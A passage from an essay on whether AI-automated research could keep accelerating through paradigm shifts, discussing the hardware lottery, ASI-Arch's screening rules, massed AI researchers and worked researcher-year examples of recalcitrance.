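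Existing equipment increases the disadvantage. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. The mathematics of training neural networks was known long before the 2010s, but for decades they were held back because ordinary processors handled it slowly. Progress accelerated when researchers began using graphics chips, which were developed for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

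The Transformer then benefited from the same chips. It can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM reads them one by one and leaves much of the chip idle. Companies have since designed chips and software around the large matrix multiplications that Transformers use. A model that needed a different kind of calculation might run ten times slower on these chips than on suitable hardware, and a laboratory could easily mistake the slowness for a fault in the idea.

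AI could remove part of this disadvantage by writing fast software for an unusual design, which currently takes specialists a long time. It couldn't remove the part that comes from the chips. The strictest form of the software argument assumes fixed hardware, which rules out new chips.

Automatic checks can make the problem worse because they usually reward immediate gains. ASI-Arch stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. It also discarded any small model whose loss was more than 10% lower than DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the model had seen the words it was supposed to predict. Both rules are reasonable, since slow runs waste computing time and very good results usually come from mistakes. But the first would eliminate a promising design that had no fast software yet, and the second would eliminate a design that really was that much better than DeltaNet.

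### Whether more researchers could afford more patience

Defenders of a rapid takeoff can reply that AIs could explore unpromising ideas for much longer than human researchers can. A scientist who spends ten years on an unfashionable theory risks her career, but a laboratory can assign a thousand copies of a model to it without putting anyone's career at risk. Neural networks survived long periods of neglect because a few researchers kept working on them, and a field with many AI researchers wouldn't have to depend on a few stubborn people.

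Suppose one in a hundred unconventional designs would eventually beat the current one, and developing each far enough to find out takes 50 researcher-years. Testing all hundred would take 5,000 researcher-years. A team of 100 people would need 50 years, but 100,000 AI researchers of the same ability could do the work in about 18 days.

This argument is strong if thinking and programming are what slow exploration, but much weaker if each design needs a lot of computing. At a million chip-hours each, the hundred designs would take 100 million chip-hours, about 36 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Small experiments would use less computing, but they could miss the designs whose advantages appear only at large scale.

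Current agents are also not very persistent. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon abandoned their most ambitious ideas. A laboratory could probably partly correct this by instructing agents to continue or by training them on longer projects. It could also keep weaker designs in an archive instead of rejecting them early, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. ASI-Arch allows some variety too, but only among its fifty highest-scoring designs.

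Patience alone is not enough, because most ideas that look bad are bad. Testing the hundred designs in the example is practical only because somebody has already excluded millions of worse ones. If all the copies judge ideas the same way, they may all exclude the same good idea, and running more copies won't recover it.

### Whether a new paradigm lowers recalcitrance or restarts it

A new paradigm can make software much easier to maintain. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, said that the neural version of Google Translate replaced about 500,000 lines of code with about 500. In Google's tests, it also made about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs. Engineers no longer had to worry about how the old phrase tables interacted.

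However, some of the difficulty had moved elsewhere. The 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a very large software library that other engineers had to maintain. The knowledge once stored in readable tables was now in weights that nobody could read, so engineers could no longer correct a bad translation by editing one entry. The new system had fewer lines of code to maintain, but its parts were more tightly coupled.

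How much a laboratory loses when the paradigm changes depends on what its tools rely on. Tests that check only a system's answers still work, just as Bun's tests worked on both the Zig and the Rust version. Google could use its old collections of translated sentences to train and test the new network. A scaffold can also keep working if the new system exchanges text in the same way. The laboratory is much more likely to lose the use of its fast low-level code, its methods for finding faults inside a model, and its knowledge of which settings work at which scale.

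A laboratory therefore has to weigh the effort of switching designs against the easier improvements that may follow. Suppose the next three doublings of an old design's efficiency would take 80, 160 and 320 researcher-years. A new design would need 100 researcher-years to catch up, including rebuilding tools, but its next three doublings would take only 10, 20 and 40. Keeping the old design is better for a single doubling (80 researcher-years instead of 110), but switching is better for all three (170 instead of 560).

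In this example, the new paradigm lowers recalcitrance for a while, but the work per doubling then rises just as steeply as before. A single switch therefore gives a one-off gain, and an AI would have to keep finding new paradigms to keep speeding up this way. If research effort doubles with efficiency, it grows eightfold over three doublings, so progress speeds up as long as each round of switching and improving takes less than eight times as much work as the last.

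That allowance seems fairly generous. But each new paradigm has to catch up with a more refined predecessor, and the easiest paradigms to find may be found first. AI has changed paradigms only a few times in about seventy years, too few to estimate how quickly the work required grows from one paradigm to the next.
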